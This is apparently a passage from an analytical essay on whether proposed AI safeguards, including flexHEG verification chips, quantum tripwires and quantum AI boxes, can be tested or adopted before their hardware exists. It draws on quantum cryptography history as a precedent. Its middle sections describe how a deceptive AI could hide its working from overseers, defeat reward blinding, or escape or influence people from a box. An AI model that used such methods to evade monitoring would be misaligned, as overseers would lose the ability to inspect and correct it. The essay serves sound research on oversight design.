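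That forecast has held up well, since by September 2026 AI had solved an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. His doubts were about models and specifications, and the other commenters pressed Omohundro on both. One noted that a programmer can prove that a program never overruns its memory, but has no way to specify that it will never set off an unknown bug in a stranger's database. Another argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Omohundro then described the narrower and much more believable aim of protecting software, cryptography and hardware from attack by AI.

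Nora Ammann, a co-author of the flexHEG report, gave a better answer on modelling in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. She suggests that scientists could rule out infection by a virus without simulating a body, by checking whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. They could forbid everything that might enter one, though this would also forbid some useful gene therapies. This answers much of Dickson's argument about complexity, although a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways than by infection. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment on present evidence, which is far more defensible than calling it the only path.

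Her answer to Dickson's question about whether the proof describes the machine is less reassuring. She proposes to settle it with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, such as a flexHEG, so one speculative mechanism would depend on another. In the flexHEG report, which Ammann co-wrote, Petrie and colleagues say that early devices will probably need occasional physical inspections, a milder form of what Dickson predicted.

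The argument from necessity therefore supports paper studies of the missing hardware and prototypes of the narrower protections that Omohundro described. If a safeguard is indispensable, it is valuable to find out early whether anyone can make it, partly because a negative answer would be a reason not to build the dangerous system. The argument does not support relying on the safeguard. It may even encourage dangerous reliance, since people who believe only one approach can work have little reason to fund others.

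### Naming a direction before it is ready

Research agendas often list work that nobody yet knows how to do. An international agenda for AI safety research, which more than 100 contributors revised around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, includes hardware-enabled mechanisms and formal verification. The case for listing them early is that funders and researchers need time to find each other, and rival companies and countries can agree on a problem before they agree on a solution.

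The wording is mostly careful. Hardware mechanisms would let countries verify one another's commitments "if successfully implemented". Methods for proving quantitative limits on an AI's behaviour are not yet practical for the most advanced systems, but further work "may help" change that. The passage on hardware is less careful about what remains to be done. It lists two open problems, making the tools efficient and fitting them into existing computing infrastructure, but it begins "Given trusted hardware". This assumes a device that a hostile state cannot secretly open, which is what flexHEG designers find hardest to achieve.

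An agenda can justify the lowest level of commitment it proposes, and perhaps a first study. The contributors say that they do not all agree on how to rank the items, so an item's inclusion is weak evidence that it deserves a large budget. Readers should be wary if an advocate presents inclusion as the endorsement of 100 experts.

### What to look for in a proposal

A speculative proposal is best judged by whether it names a result that would make its authors give it up. Petrie and colleagues name none for flexHEGs as a whole, because some weaker variant could always survive a failed test. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that their proposal is needed, which no experiment could refute. A usable condition might be to end the project if a hired team with $5 million can open every prototype within a month without setting off its alarm.

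A good proposal also separates what has been shown from what its authors hope for. The flexHEG report does this fairly well, making clear that confidential computing is on sale but an enclosure able to resist a state is not. *Provably safe systems* is less consistent. It lists its unsolved problems frankly, but elsewhere it compares the guarantees of provably compliant hardware to laws of physics and says in the present tense that "the hardware can't run non-compliant code", although no such hardware exists.

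Finally, the text should name the hardware it depends on and say how well that hardware must perform. "Trusted hardware" is too vague, because a chip that resists a thief may not resist an intelligence agency. "An enclosure that a state's engineers cannot open undetected" is specific enough for engineers to try to build and attackers to try to break. Authors can leave such details out of a one-line agenda entry because they are asking for so little, but anyone asking for a prototype budget or a new export rule should supply them.

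## Can a mechanism be tested without its hardware? Evidence from quantum computing

Physicists and mathematicians have designed mechanisms for quantum devices since about 1970, mostly with no device to try them on. Enough hardware now exists to check some of their work, and critics have refuted other parts without any hardware.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. Physicists write this as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ and call the weights α and β amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The qubit is then in the measured state, and the original amplitudes are lost. A set of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of 0s and 1s, so 50 qubits have about a thousand trillion. A quantum program makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, but its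 user still reads only one string at the end. The user can't copy the final state before measuring it to get more readings, because no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state.

### Money that nobody could print

Around 1970, Stephen Wiesner, then a graduate student at Columbia University, realized that this limit on copying could stop forgers. A journal rejected his paper, and it was not published until 1983. Each banknote in his scheme would carry a serial number and a row of qubits. The bank would put each qubit into one of four states (0, 1 or one of two different equal mixtures of 0 and 1) and keep a secret record of its choices. One kind of measurement tells 0 from 1 but scrambles the mixtures, and another tells the mixtures apart but scrambles 0 and 1. The bank knows which measurement to use on each qubit, but a forger has to guess, and wrong guesses damage the note.

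In 2012 Abel Molina, Thomas Vidick and John Watrous proved that no forger can turn one note of n qubits into two that both pass the bank's test with a probability above (3/4)ⁿ. That is about 0.3 per cent for 20 qubits and 3 in 10 trillion for 100. The proof relies only on the rules of quantum mechanics, so they did not need a physical banknote.

Theorists also found a flaw in the scheme without having a physical banknote to test. If the bank returns the notes it has tested, a forger can alter one qubit at a time, see whether the note still passes, and gradually learn the secret. Daniel Nagaj and colleagues showed in 2014 that a forger can learn it even if the bank destroys notes that fail, by disturbing each qubit so slightly that the note almost always passes and repeating this over many visits. To prevent this, the bank would have to issue a new note after every test. The (3/4)ⁿ proof was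 correct, but it covered only a forger who had a single note and could not submit notes to the bank for testing.

Theory alone could not provide the hardware for Wiesner's banknotes. Qubits lose their state as they interact with their surroundings, and nobody can make a cheap, pocket-sized memory that holds them for as long as a banknote circulates. But in 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard adapted Wiesner's idea to send secret keys using single particles of light, so that an eavesdropper would leave traces. Companies now sell equipment that does this.

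That equipment shows that a device can be insecure even when its security proof is correct. In 2010 Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues shone bright light into the detectors of two commercial systems. The light blinded the detectors to single particles and let the researchers control what the detectors registered, so an eavesdropper could learn the whole key without leaving the expected traces. The security proofs had assumed that detectors respond to single particles in a certain way, and the researchers found by experimenting on the products that these detectors could be made to respond differently.

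### Correcting errors before there was a computer

In the mid-1990s many physicists doubted that a large quantum computer could ever work. Qubits constantly pick up errors, and the usual remedy, comparing copies, seemed impossible because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one disturbs it. In 1995 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way around both problems.

A simplified version of Shor's code uses three qubits. The designer spreads a state over all three, as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩, instead of copying it. The machine then checks whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has flipped, and the machine flips it back. Neither check reveals whether the qubits are 0s or 1s, so the superposition survives. The repair fails only when at least two qubits flip, which happens about 3 times in 10,000 if each flips independently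 with a probability of 1 per cent. The full code used nine qubits because quantum states also suffer a kind of error that bits do not.

The checks themselves cause errors, so adding more of them could make matters worse. Several groups proved in 1996 and 1997 that it need not. Their threshold theorem shows that if the error rate of each operation is below a certain level, a designer can make the whole computation as reliable as desired by using more qubits. For a common modern design, the error rate of the protected qubit is roughly

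ε = A × (p/p*)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the error rate of the parts, p* is the threshold, A is a constant and d measures the size of the code. If p is below p*, every increase in d makes ε smaller. If p is above it, every increase makes ε larger. Early estimates of the threshold were often between one error in a million operations and one in ten thousand. Better codes later raised it to about one in a hundred, so theorists made the engineers' target far easier to hit before anyone could aim at it.

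Google's researchers got a real chip clearly below the threshold in 2024. Each time they enlarged the code by one step, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.14. Their largest version used 101 qubits and had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle. If the trend continues, one protected qubit with an error rate of one in a million would require about 1,460 physical qubits.

This is the best evidence that people can work out a mechanism correctly decades before its hardware exists. But the theorem assumes that errors strike different qubits more or less independently, and when the same researchers used a simpler code to look for very rare failures, they found that a burst of errors hit many qubits together about once an hour. Engineers may well be able to prevent such bursts, but the theorem could not have predicted them, and engineers had to build the chip to learn how often they occur.

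### Codes against a computer nobody has built

In 1994, before anyone had built even a two-qubit computer, Shor published a method that a large quantum computer could use to quickly factor huge numbers and solve a related problem called the discrete logarithm. Almost all public-key encryption on the internet relies on one of these problems being hard, so such a computer could break it.

Some replacements were available from the start, since Robert McEliece had proposed a code based on different mathematics in 1978. Many later ones use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In 2005 Oded Regev introduced a problem that underlies several of them, called learning with errors. Someone publishes a table of random numbers A and a list of results

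b = As + e (mod q)

where s is a secret list of numbers, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Without the errors, anyone could recover s with school algebra. With them, nobody knows a fast way to do it, on an ordinary computer or a quantum one.

In 2016, NIST asked for candidate algorithms to resist quantum attacks, and it accepted 69 of them for the first round. It published the first three standards in 2024, thirty years after Shor discovered his algorithm. Two of them, ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys, and ML-DSA, which signs documents, rely on lattice problems being hard to solve.

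A cryptographic scheme meant to resist quantum computers must also resist ordinary ones, and anyone can test that today. SIKE, a candidate under review by NIST, hid its secret in a chain of steps between elliptic curves. For two people to arrive at the same key, each also had to publish where the steps took certain points. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to show how to recover the secret from those extra points. According to Anthropic's report *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack broke SIKE completely in an hour on a laptop. Experts had studied the basic design for eleven years, and NIST had moved SIKE into a fourth round of review that same month. Earlier in 2022 Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, one of NIST's finalists, on a laptop over a weekend.

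These failures did little harm because hardly anything depended on the codes. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on live web traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established code, so an attacker would have had to break both. NIST had also kept candidates from several branches of mathematics under consideration. This was close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open and make mistakes easy to correct.

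AI has made such tests faster. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate for another NIST standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Finding the attack took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its strength, but much of its appeal was that its keys were compact.

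Some attacks are much easier to check than others. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), anyone can run the code for an attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers keys. A claimed speedup is harder to check when the attack needs too much computation for anyone to run. Claude took a week to find such a speedup against a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

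Attacks that need a quantum computer are harder still to test, because nobody can run them at full scale. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum method for solving some of the lattice problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice, n, grows very large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks of that size. At these sizes the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes it much less efficient than previously known attacks.

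In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, but says that cryptographers should reassess key strength. CIRG expect someone to improve the attack soon, and recommend that NIST standardise more codes based on different designs. They also mention slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers, which use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly any computer must solve certain logic problems. Cryptographers can therefore test a code against attacks by machines that do not exist, but only attacks that someone has already thought of.

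### A different threat arrives first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always been there. Neither company named the affected codes or published its methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

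Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The cryptography engineer Valsorda inferred from the wording that the 256-bit elliptic curves used across the web are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). The companies have not confirmed this. They now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

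So a defence built against quantum computers is now the main remedy for a different threat. This was only partly luck. Shor's method breaks the old codes by attacking particular mathematical problems, so the new codes could not depend on those problems. That made them likely to survive any other attack on the same problems. But AI is now finding flaws in post-quantum designs too, including HAWK.

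Unlike most of the flexHEG proposal's side benefits, this one would not have come anyway. Without Shor's algorithm, it is hard to see why NIST would have spent eight years replacing codes that nobody knew how to break. If NIST had waited for a working quantum computer and begun its search in December 2026, the same process would have produced standards in about 2034. AI might have shortened the process, but it would also have helped attackers in the meantime.

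Encryption had another reason for an early start that few safeguards share. A spy can record a message today and decrypt it once a suitable machine exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality: if x is the number of years that information must stay secret, y the years it will take to switch to new codes and z the years until someone can break the old ones, then people are already too late if

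x + y > z

A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs 10 years to change its systems should begin 30 years before the attack becomes possible. A monitor for a dangerous AI has to be ready when the AI starts running, but it does not need to be in place decades earlier.

The success of post-quantum cryptography therefore supports early work on defences that run on existing computers, that anyone can try to break, and that guard against a threat with a precise mathematical description. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in a code should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and not from an absence of attacks. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of SIKE supports her argument, since nobody knew of a serious attack on it until the month it was broken.

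### Three rules of thumb about quantum AI

Sevilla and Moreno wrote their 2019 article because they had disagreed about whether existing alignment research would still be useful if advanced AI ran on quantum hardware. They reduced the physics to three heuristics.

Quantum computers can solve some problems in fewer steps than ordinary computers, which is called quantum speedup. An ordinary computer could do anything a quantum computer can if it had exponentially more time, but the quantum advantage is usually much smaller. For example, a quantum computer can search a million unsorted entries in about a thousand steps instead of a million. The speedup over the best known ordinary method is exponential only for some problems, such as factoring.

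Quantum obfuscation means nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it is working. Measuring the state destroys part of it, copying it is impossible, and reconstructing it takes a number of repeated runs that grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Quantum isolation means the computer cannot affect the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

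They argued that quantum speedup would not help with the hardest part of alignment, which they thought was stating the problem precisely. They knew of no case in which quantum computing had helped formalise such a problem. It had only sped up solutions to well-defined problems. But they worried that some crude and opaque AI designs that are now too slow to use could become practical with the extra speed.

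They also divided safety methods into incentive design, which means building an AI so that it has good reasons to pursue the right goals, and active oversight, which means watching an AI that may be unsafe and stepping in if something looks wrong. A proof about an AI's incentives should hold on any chip, just as safety researchers need not ask whether an AI uses graphics chips or ordinary processors. Sevilla and Moreno argue that if the proof fails once the AI gets a faster computer, the design was never safe. Obfuscation could cause problems only for oversight, and they found four places where it might.

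### What a quantum overseer could do

The quantum tripwire is the most developed of these ideas. A designer adds one qubit to the machine as a flag. One operation sets the flag to 1 in any branch of the superposition where the AI has done something forbidden, and another freezes that branch. The overseer then uses a procedure called amplitude estimation to check that the flag is still 0 in every branch, and shuts the AI down if it is not.

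That check requires a lot of computation. Suppose the computation has 2⁶⁰ equally weighted branches and the AI misbehaves in one. An overseer who only measured the flag would expect to need about 10¹⁸ runs to catch it. Amplitude estimation needs about the square root of that number, or a billion. At a thousandth of a second per run, that reduces the time from 36 million years to 12 days. With 2¹⁰⁰ branches, however, even amplitude estimation takes about 36,000 years. It also has to run the same computation forwards and backwards many times, which is impossible once the AI has exchanged messages with the outside world.

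A less demanding version seems possible if the overseer only wants to stop the forbidden act and doesn't need to know whether the AI would have attempted it. Like the agreement checks in error correction, measuring the flag reveals one fact about the qubits and leaves the rest alone. If the result is 1, the overseer stops the machine. If it is 0, the measurement has removed the forbidden branches, and the others continue undisturbed. It is then hard to define "something forbidden" as an exact condition on the qubits. Designers of ordinary monitors face the same difficulty, but they can look through an AI's internal records to learn what bad behaviour looks like. Obfuscation would prevent the designer of a quantum monitor from doing this.

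Quantum computing would also give a deceptive AI a better excuse for hiding its working. If an ordinary program starts to encrypt its working when it has no need for secrecy, an overseer has good grounds for suspicion. But a quantum program has to keep its working in a superposition to be fast, so Sevilla and Moreno point out that hidden information would not show whether the AI was being deceptive. They add that an AI might not need quantum physics to hide its plans, because it could use quantum-resistant encryption on an ordinary computer.

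Adversarial blinding aims to stop an AI from working out how its rewards are calculated, since an AI that understood the calculation could cheat. It assumes that the overseer has a quantum computer and the AI does not. The overseer could then base part of the reward on numbers drawn from a pattern that only a quantum computer can produce efficiently. This fails once the AI gets access to a quantum computer. It is also unclear what the overseer would gain over keeping an ordinary random key secret, which needs no new hardware.

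Informed oversight has the same weakness. It requires an overseer who can check a more capable AI's behaviour without ever-growing effort. A quantum computer might let the overseer complete, in a reasonable time, some checks that would take the AI exponentially longer. An AI with a quantum computer could even design and vet a stronger successor without one. Sevilla and Moreno doubt that anyone could reliably keep the successor away from quantum hardware until it had been vetted. The speedup is also only quadratic for most problems, so the overseer's advantage on them would be modest.

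Boxing means cutting an AI off from the world so that it cannot cause harm. Running an AI on a quantum computer does not by itself box it. Superposition survives only in isolation, but an AI that gives up part of its superposition can act on the outside world like any other program. Engineers struggle to stop qubits from interacting with their surroundings by accident, so it would be strange to expect the same isolation to hold against an AI trying to break it.

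### Monitoring has become common

Sevilla and Moreno expected quantum computing to matter so little partly because most of the work in the three research agendas they reviewed was incentive design, which obfuscation does not affect.

That premise has become less plausible. Many of the areas that specialists rated most promising in O'Brien and colleagues' survey involve testing or monitoring AI systems, and the international research agenda revised in Singapore in 2026 also covers monitoring. If an AI reasoned inside a quantum computer instead of in ordinary language that researchers can read, its overseers would lose much more than they would have in 2019.

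Their conclusion still holds, but for a different reason: today's AI models run on ordinary chips. Even if quantum computers become useful to these models, the loss would be serious only if much of the AI's own thinking, not just certain calculations, moved onto quantum hardware. Companies could avoid that with a rule that keeps the thinking on ordinary chips, and for most tasks they would give up only a quadratic speedup. The rule needs no new device and would be much easier to adopt before anyone had built a business on quantum AI.

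The two researchers also sensibly saw little point in going further unless people became fairly confident that quantum computers would arrive before transformative AI and be a core part of it. People are not yet fairly confident of either. The growth of monitoring is a reason to check again from time to time, but not yet a reason to build a tripwire. Each check would take a few days.

### Boxes with a very small chance of failure

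Other writers have been more hopeful about quantum boxes. *Quantum AI Box*, a forum post that its writer labelled "armchair computer science", describes a machine that can split time into a² separate timelines and runs the AI in just one. If the AI tries to affect anything outside the machine's memory, then under the model's laws only one timeline, chosen at random, survives, so the AI escapes with probability 1/a². If a = 1,000, that probability is one in a million, and the machine takes about a thousand times as long to run. If the AI behaves, a standard quantum technique called amplitude amplification recovers its answer from among the empty timelines.

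Readers with some knowledge of the field were not persuaded. One, who had published in quantum information theory, said the post made no sense as written. Another objected that quantum computers cannot run arbitrary computations in parallel and combine the results at will. The writer replied, fairly, that the scheme needs only a² timelines, not an exponential number, but gave no rigorous argument that amplitude amplification would work here. Amplitude amplification normally repeats the computation about a times, and each repetition gives the AI another chance. The true risk is therefore probably well above 1/a², even if the rest of the scheme is sound.

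A few forum comments served as a first feasibility study. One commenter also asked what counts as affecting the outside world, since any change in a computer's memory physically affects its surroundings. A larger gap is that people want answers from a boxed AI, and once they read one, the AI can influence them without breaking any hardware. The post had included a way to filter the answers, but its writer later withdrew that part and conceded that the argument was only about how safe a box could be, not how useful.

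A much more elaborate containment proposal, from February 2026, would build a barrier of quantum states into the hardware that runs the AI. An AI that computes in the ordinary way could not work out those states, however intelligent it was. Any attempt to break through would disturb the quantum states on which the AI's own reasoning depends, an effect the proposal calls a pain mechanism. The proposal includes seven theorems and an analysis of six kinds of attack, and it estimates the chance of a breach at about 10⁻²³.

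The theorems depend partly on the assumption that BPP ≠ BQP, which means that quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems that ordinary computers, even with random choices, cannot. Most experts believe this, but they also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Even if the assumption is true, it implies only that some problems, as they grow, become unmanageable for ordinary computers, not that a particular barrier of a particular size is hard to break. An attack that is fast in theory can also be useless in practice, as the lattice attack of November 2026 is at the sizes people use.

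The author also argues that a known proof that containment is impossible applies only if the AI and its container compute in the same way. If this is the familiar proof that no program can decide in every case what another program will do, it also applies to a quantum container. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, given enough time, so a quantum computer cannot decide anything that is undecidable for an ordinary one.

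The figure of 10⁻²³ describes the model, and no experiment could confirm it. At a million attempted breaches a second, 10²³ attempts would take about 3 billion years. Probabilities this small usually come from multiplying larger ones. Six independent barriers that each failed once in 6,800 attempts would give roughly 10⁻²³, but a flaw common to all six would make the product meaningless.

The chance that a real device fails also includes the chance that the model is wrong:

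P(breach) = P(model right) × 10⁻²³ + P(model wrong) × P(breach if the model is wrong)

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, and a 10 per cent chance of a breach if it does. Together these give a chance of about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred million trillion times the claimed 10⁻²³. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in 2010 about reassurances that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth. The makers of the key-distribution systems also had sound proofs, but their detectors failed under a bright light. An honest version of the containment claim would give the probability of a breach by the six attacks considered, on a device that behaves exactly as the theorems assume.

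### What a designer could test today

A team that wanted to study the quantum tripwire now could answer some of its questions properly and others hardly at all.

| Question about the tripwire | Can anyone answer it before the hardware exists? |
|---|---|
| Does the flag go up in every forbidden branch and in no other? | Yes, by proof, or by simulating a small version |
| How many runs does it take to find one bad branch among many? | Yes, by calculation |
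| Can an AI get round it by a known method? | Yes, for the methods people have thought of |
| Do the flag and its checks work on noisy qubits? | Only roughly, because nobody knows how the noise will behave |
| How much will it slow the machine down, and at what cost? | Only within a very wide range |
| Will operators install it correctly and stop the AI when the flag goes up? | No |

Simulation is useful for testing a mechanism without quantum hardware. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one exactly by storing every amplitude. Thirty qubits need about 17 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer has, while fifty need about 18 million gigabytes. Thirty qubits are far too few for an AI, but they are enough to run a toy program that sometimes breaks a rule and check whether the flag catches it. A mistake in the logic would probably show up at that size, and a team could look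 for one in weeks. A successful test would provide little evidence about how the mechanism would work on a machine with a million qubits.

Estimates of the resources a computation needs can change a great deal without any new hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that a quantum computer would need 20 million noisy qubits to break a standard 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to under a million qubits and less than a week, assuming physical qubits of similar quality. The first estimate was careful, but anyone using it to plan a defence would have relied on a qubit count about twenty times too high. An early estimate of the resources a tripwire needs could be wrong by at least as much, in either direction.

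How people will use a mechanism is hardest to test in advance. Even well-studied codes fail when programmers make mistakes in applying them, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. Ryan warned users of the new standards that changing keys in a hurry was more likely to expose their data than leaving the keys alone. Post-quantum cryptography runs on existing machines, so engineers can observe their users. But the designer of a tripwire for a quantum AI would have to guess who will operate the AI, what they will want from it, and how many false alarms they will tolerate before they switch the monitor off.

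## Can it be ready in time and adopted? Evidence from AI chips

Engineers who design safeguards for AI chips have to guess less, because the chips, the data centres and their operators already exist. They are less sure whether they can finish in time and whether anyone will install the result. FlexHEGs are a good case study of both problems because their designers published a detailed plan and revised it within a year.

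### How a flexHEG would work

Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. In the flexHEG design, each chip shares a sealed enclosure with its memory and a guarantee processor, a smaller and simpler chip whose plans anyone can inspect. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can monitor the data and instructions that go in and the results that come out. It can also encrypt those results so that only approved recipients can read them.

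The guarantee processor holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign claims about what the chip has done, such as which safety tests a model has passed. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a claim came from that device unaltered. If sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure, a circuit wipes the key so that the device can no longer sign anything. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The circuit could optionally also blow microscopic fuses across the AI chip, ruining it.

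As another option, the guarantee processor could enforce rules, for example by blocking very large training runs that lack a licence. Either the owner or a group of states could set the rules, and the group could require, say, four of six states to sign each change. To prevent owners from ignoring new rules, the device could stop working after three months without an update.

The enclosure is the hardest part to build. In April 2025, only four devices on the market, all for cryptography, had the highest rating under the main US standard for tamper resistance. An AI chip is harder to seal because it gets so hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through without letting a probe in. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break into the best enclosures now on sale, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. If opening one enclosure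 cost $1 million, a state that needed 10,000 chips would have to spend $10 billion.

### Proving that a training run stayed under a limit

Regulators already use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but that regulators rely on the companies' own figures. A flexHEG could check these figures without revealing how a company trained its model.

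Each guarantee processor starts with a new identity number and a count of zero, and counts the operations its own chip performs. Whenever the chip sends a result to another chip, the processor attaches a log listing every chip that contributed and how much each did. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip. If cᵢ is the figure for chip i, the total is

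C = Σ cᵢ

Suppose the limit is 10,000 operations and three chips work on a model:

| Step | Log after the step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B | A 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 more and sends the result back to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A does 500 more and sends the result to C | A 2,500, B 1,000 | 3,500 |
| C combines it with 4,000 operations of its own | A 2,500, B 1,000, C 4,000 | 7,500 |

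The separate entries prevent double counting. If A had kept only a running total, it would have added the 3,000 that came back from B to its own 2,000 and recorded 5,000. At the end, the guarantee processor can sign a claim that the model took fewer than 10,000 operations, without disclosing the true figure. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log for a million chips would fill only about 30 megabytes.

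A company could try to cheat by stopping at the limit, exporting the half-trained model and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, auditors could inspect incoming data, or the devices could block large amounts of data until the data was several months old. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and the delay was three months, the company would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ operations.

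The scheme still depends on an accurate count inside each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could supply one, but Ansari points out that engineers built them for debugging and that anyone who controls the chip's firmware, its built-in software, can access them. The log also covers only the model it comes with. To prove that it had trained no larger model, a company would have to account for everything its chips had done, and inspectors would still have to look for chips outside the system.

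### How research changed the idea

Dalrymple originally imagined a chip that would enforce agreed rules without reporting to anyone. Such a chip would have to be flawless. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described a version that would disable the chip if it detected tampering. In the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, Dalrymple and his co-authors were unsure whether a flexHEG could be secure enough at an acceptable price. By April 2025 they doubted that early versions could work as Dalrymple had imagined. They kept enforcement as an option but made verification a major alternative, in which users choose or agree to prove what they have done.

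They had several reasons besides the limits on what a chip can observe and the need for inspections. The original vision protected privacy by banning certain future rules, such as one that made devices report their location. To enforce that ban, engineers would have to define terms like "backdoor" in a formal language and put the definitions in permanent firmware. They would have to get that firmware right the first time, while leaving it flexible enough for rules nobody had thought of yet. Even if they succeeded, the people with power over the rules might refuse to accept limits on that power. States might also see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and an agreement that relied on such rules could be less stable than one that relied on verification.

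Petrie and colleagues concluded that the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea was to leave out forced updates and use the devices only for verification. This also makes the enclosure easier to build, because a device that doesn't enforce rules doesn't have to disable the chip before an attacker can bypass them. Verification only requires that nobody could tamper with many devices without leaving evidence for an inspector to find.

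This was a good use of early research. It took less than a year and changed what engineers should build first, before anyone had paid for a factory to make the wrong device. In Ord's terms, it was course setting. Arguably, finding the main objections required no engineering and a good critic could have listed them in a week, which is a reason to seek such criticism earlier. The designers did publish the objections to their own idea. In effect, the first proposal failed and a more modest one replaced it, but a casual reader could easily miss the failure because both are called flexHEG.

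### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne hoped to see flexHEGs in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. By their own estimates, a version built into new chips could not meet that date. They estimated that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for advanced AI. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, the earliest date would have been around the beginning of 2029.

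Adding a unit to existing chips would be faster. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put it in the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the rest of the data centre, because companies other than the chipmaker can replace that component. Amazon already installs its own controllers. But a retrofitted unit may be easier for an attacker to disconnect than one inside the chip.

An earlier estimate comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It allows between 18 months and four years of work by leading firms to make the hardware secure enough. According to Ansari, the full report adds another four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread. The forecasting essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, from early 2026, is more pessimistic:

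| Version | Source | Years until widely used |
|---|---|---|
| Built into new chips | Petrie and Aarne | 3.7 to 7.9 |
| Built into new chips | CNAS, with Ansari's figure for deployment | 5.5 to 8 |
| Built in and fully tamper-proof | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 6 to 12 |
| Retrofitted, or a firmware update | Petrie and Aarne | 2 to 4, if integration is easy |
| Retrofitted, showing signs of tampering | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3 to 8 |

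The essay's range for built-in devices is longer partly because it sets a stricter goal, that the devices withstand a state's attacks without any inspections. Its range for retrofitted devices may be too long, because it adds one to four years of development to Petrie and Aarne's two to four years, which seem to include development already.

If manufacturers began now, in December 2026, retrofitted devices would come into use between late 2028 and late 2030, and built-in ones between mid-2030 and late 2034, based on Petrie and Aarne's figures. Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, which would make either version more likely than not to be ready in time. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, both would be too late, and only checks that use existing hardware could help.

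More researchers would not shorten this schedule much. Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects totaling roughly 40 to 90 person-years before integration. Much of this work can proceed in parallel, so a well-funded team could finish it in a few years. Most of the delay in the built-in version comes from chip design cycles and the gradual replacement of old chips, which have to happen in order. This is good evidence for serial depth, although the longest steps are industrial rather than intellectual.

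Ansari adds a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on when dangerous AI arrives. Governments could require such hardware fairly easily today because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Chipmaking is becoming less concentrated, and Ansari estimates that the opportunity may last only about as long as the hardware would take to develop.

### A prototype, and then a pause

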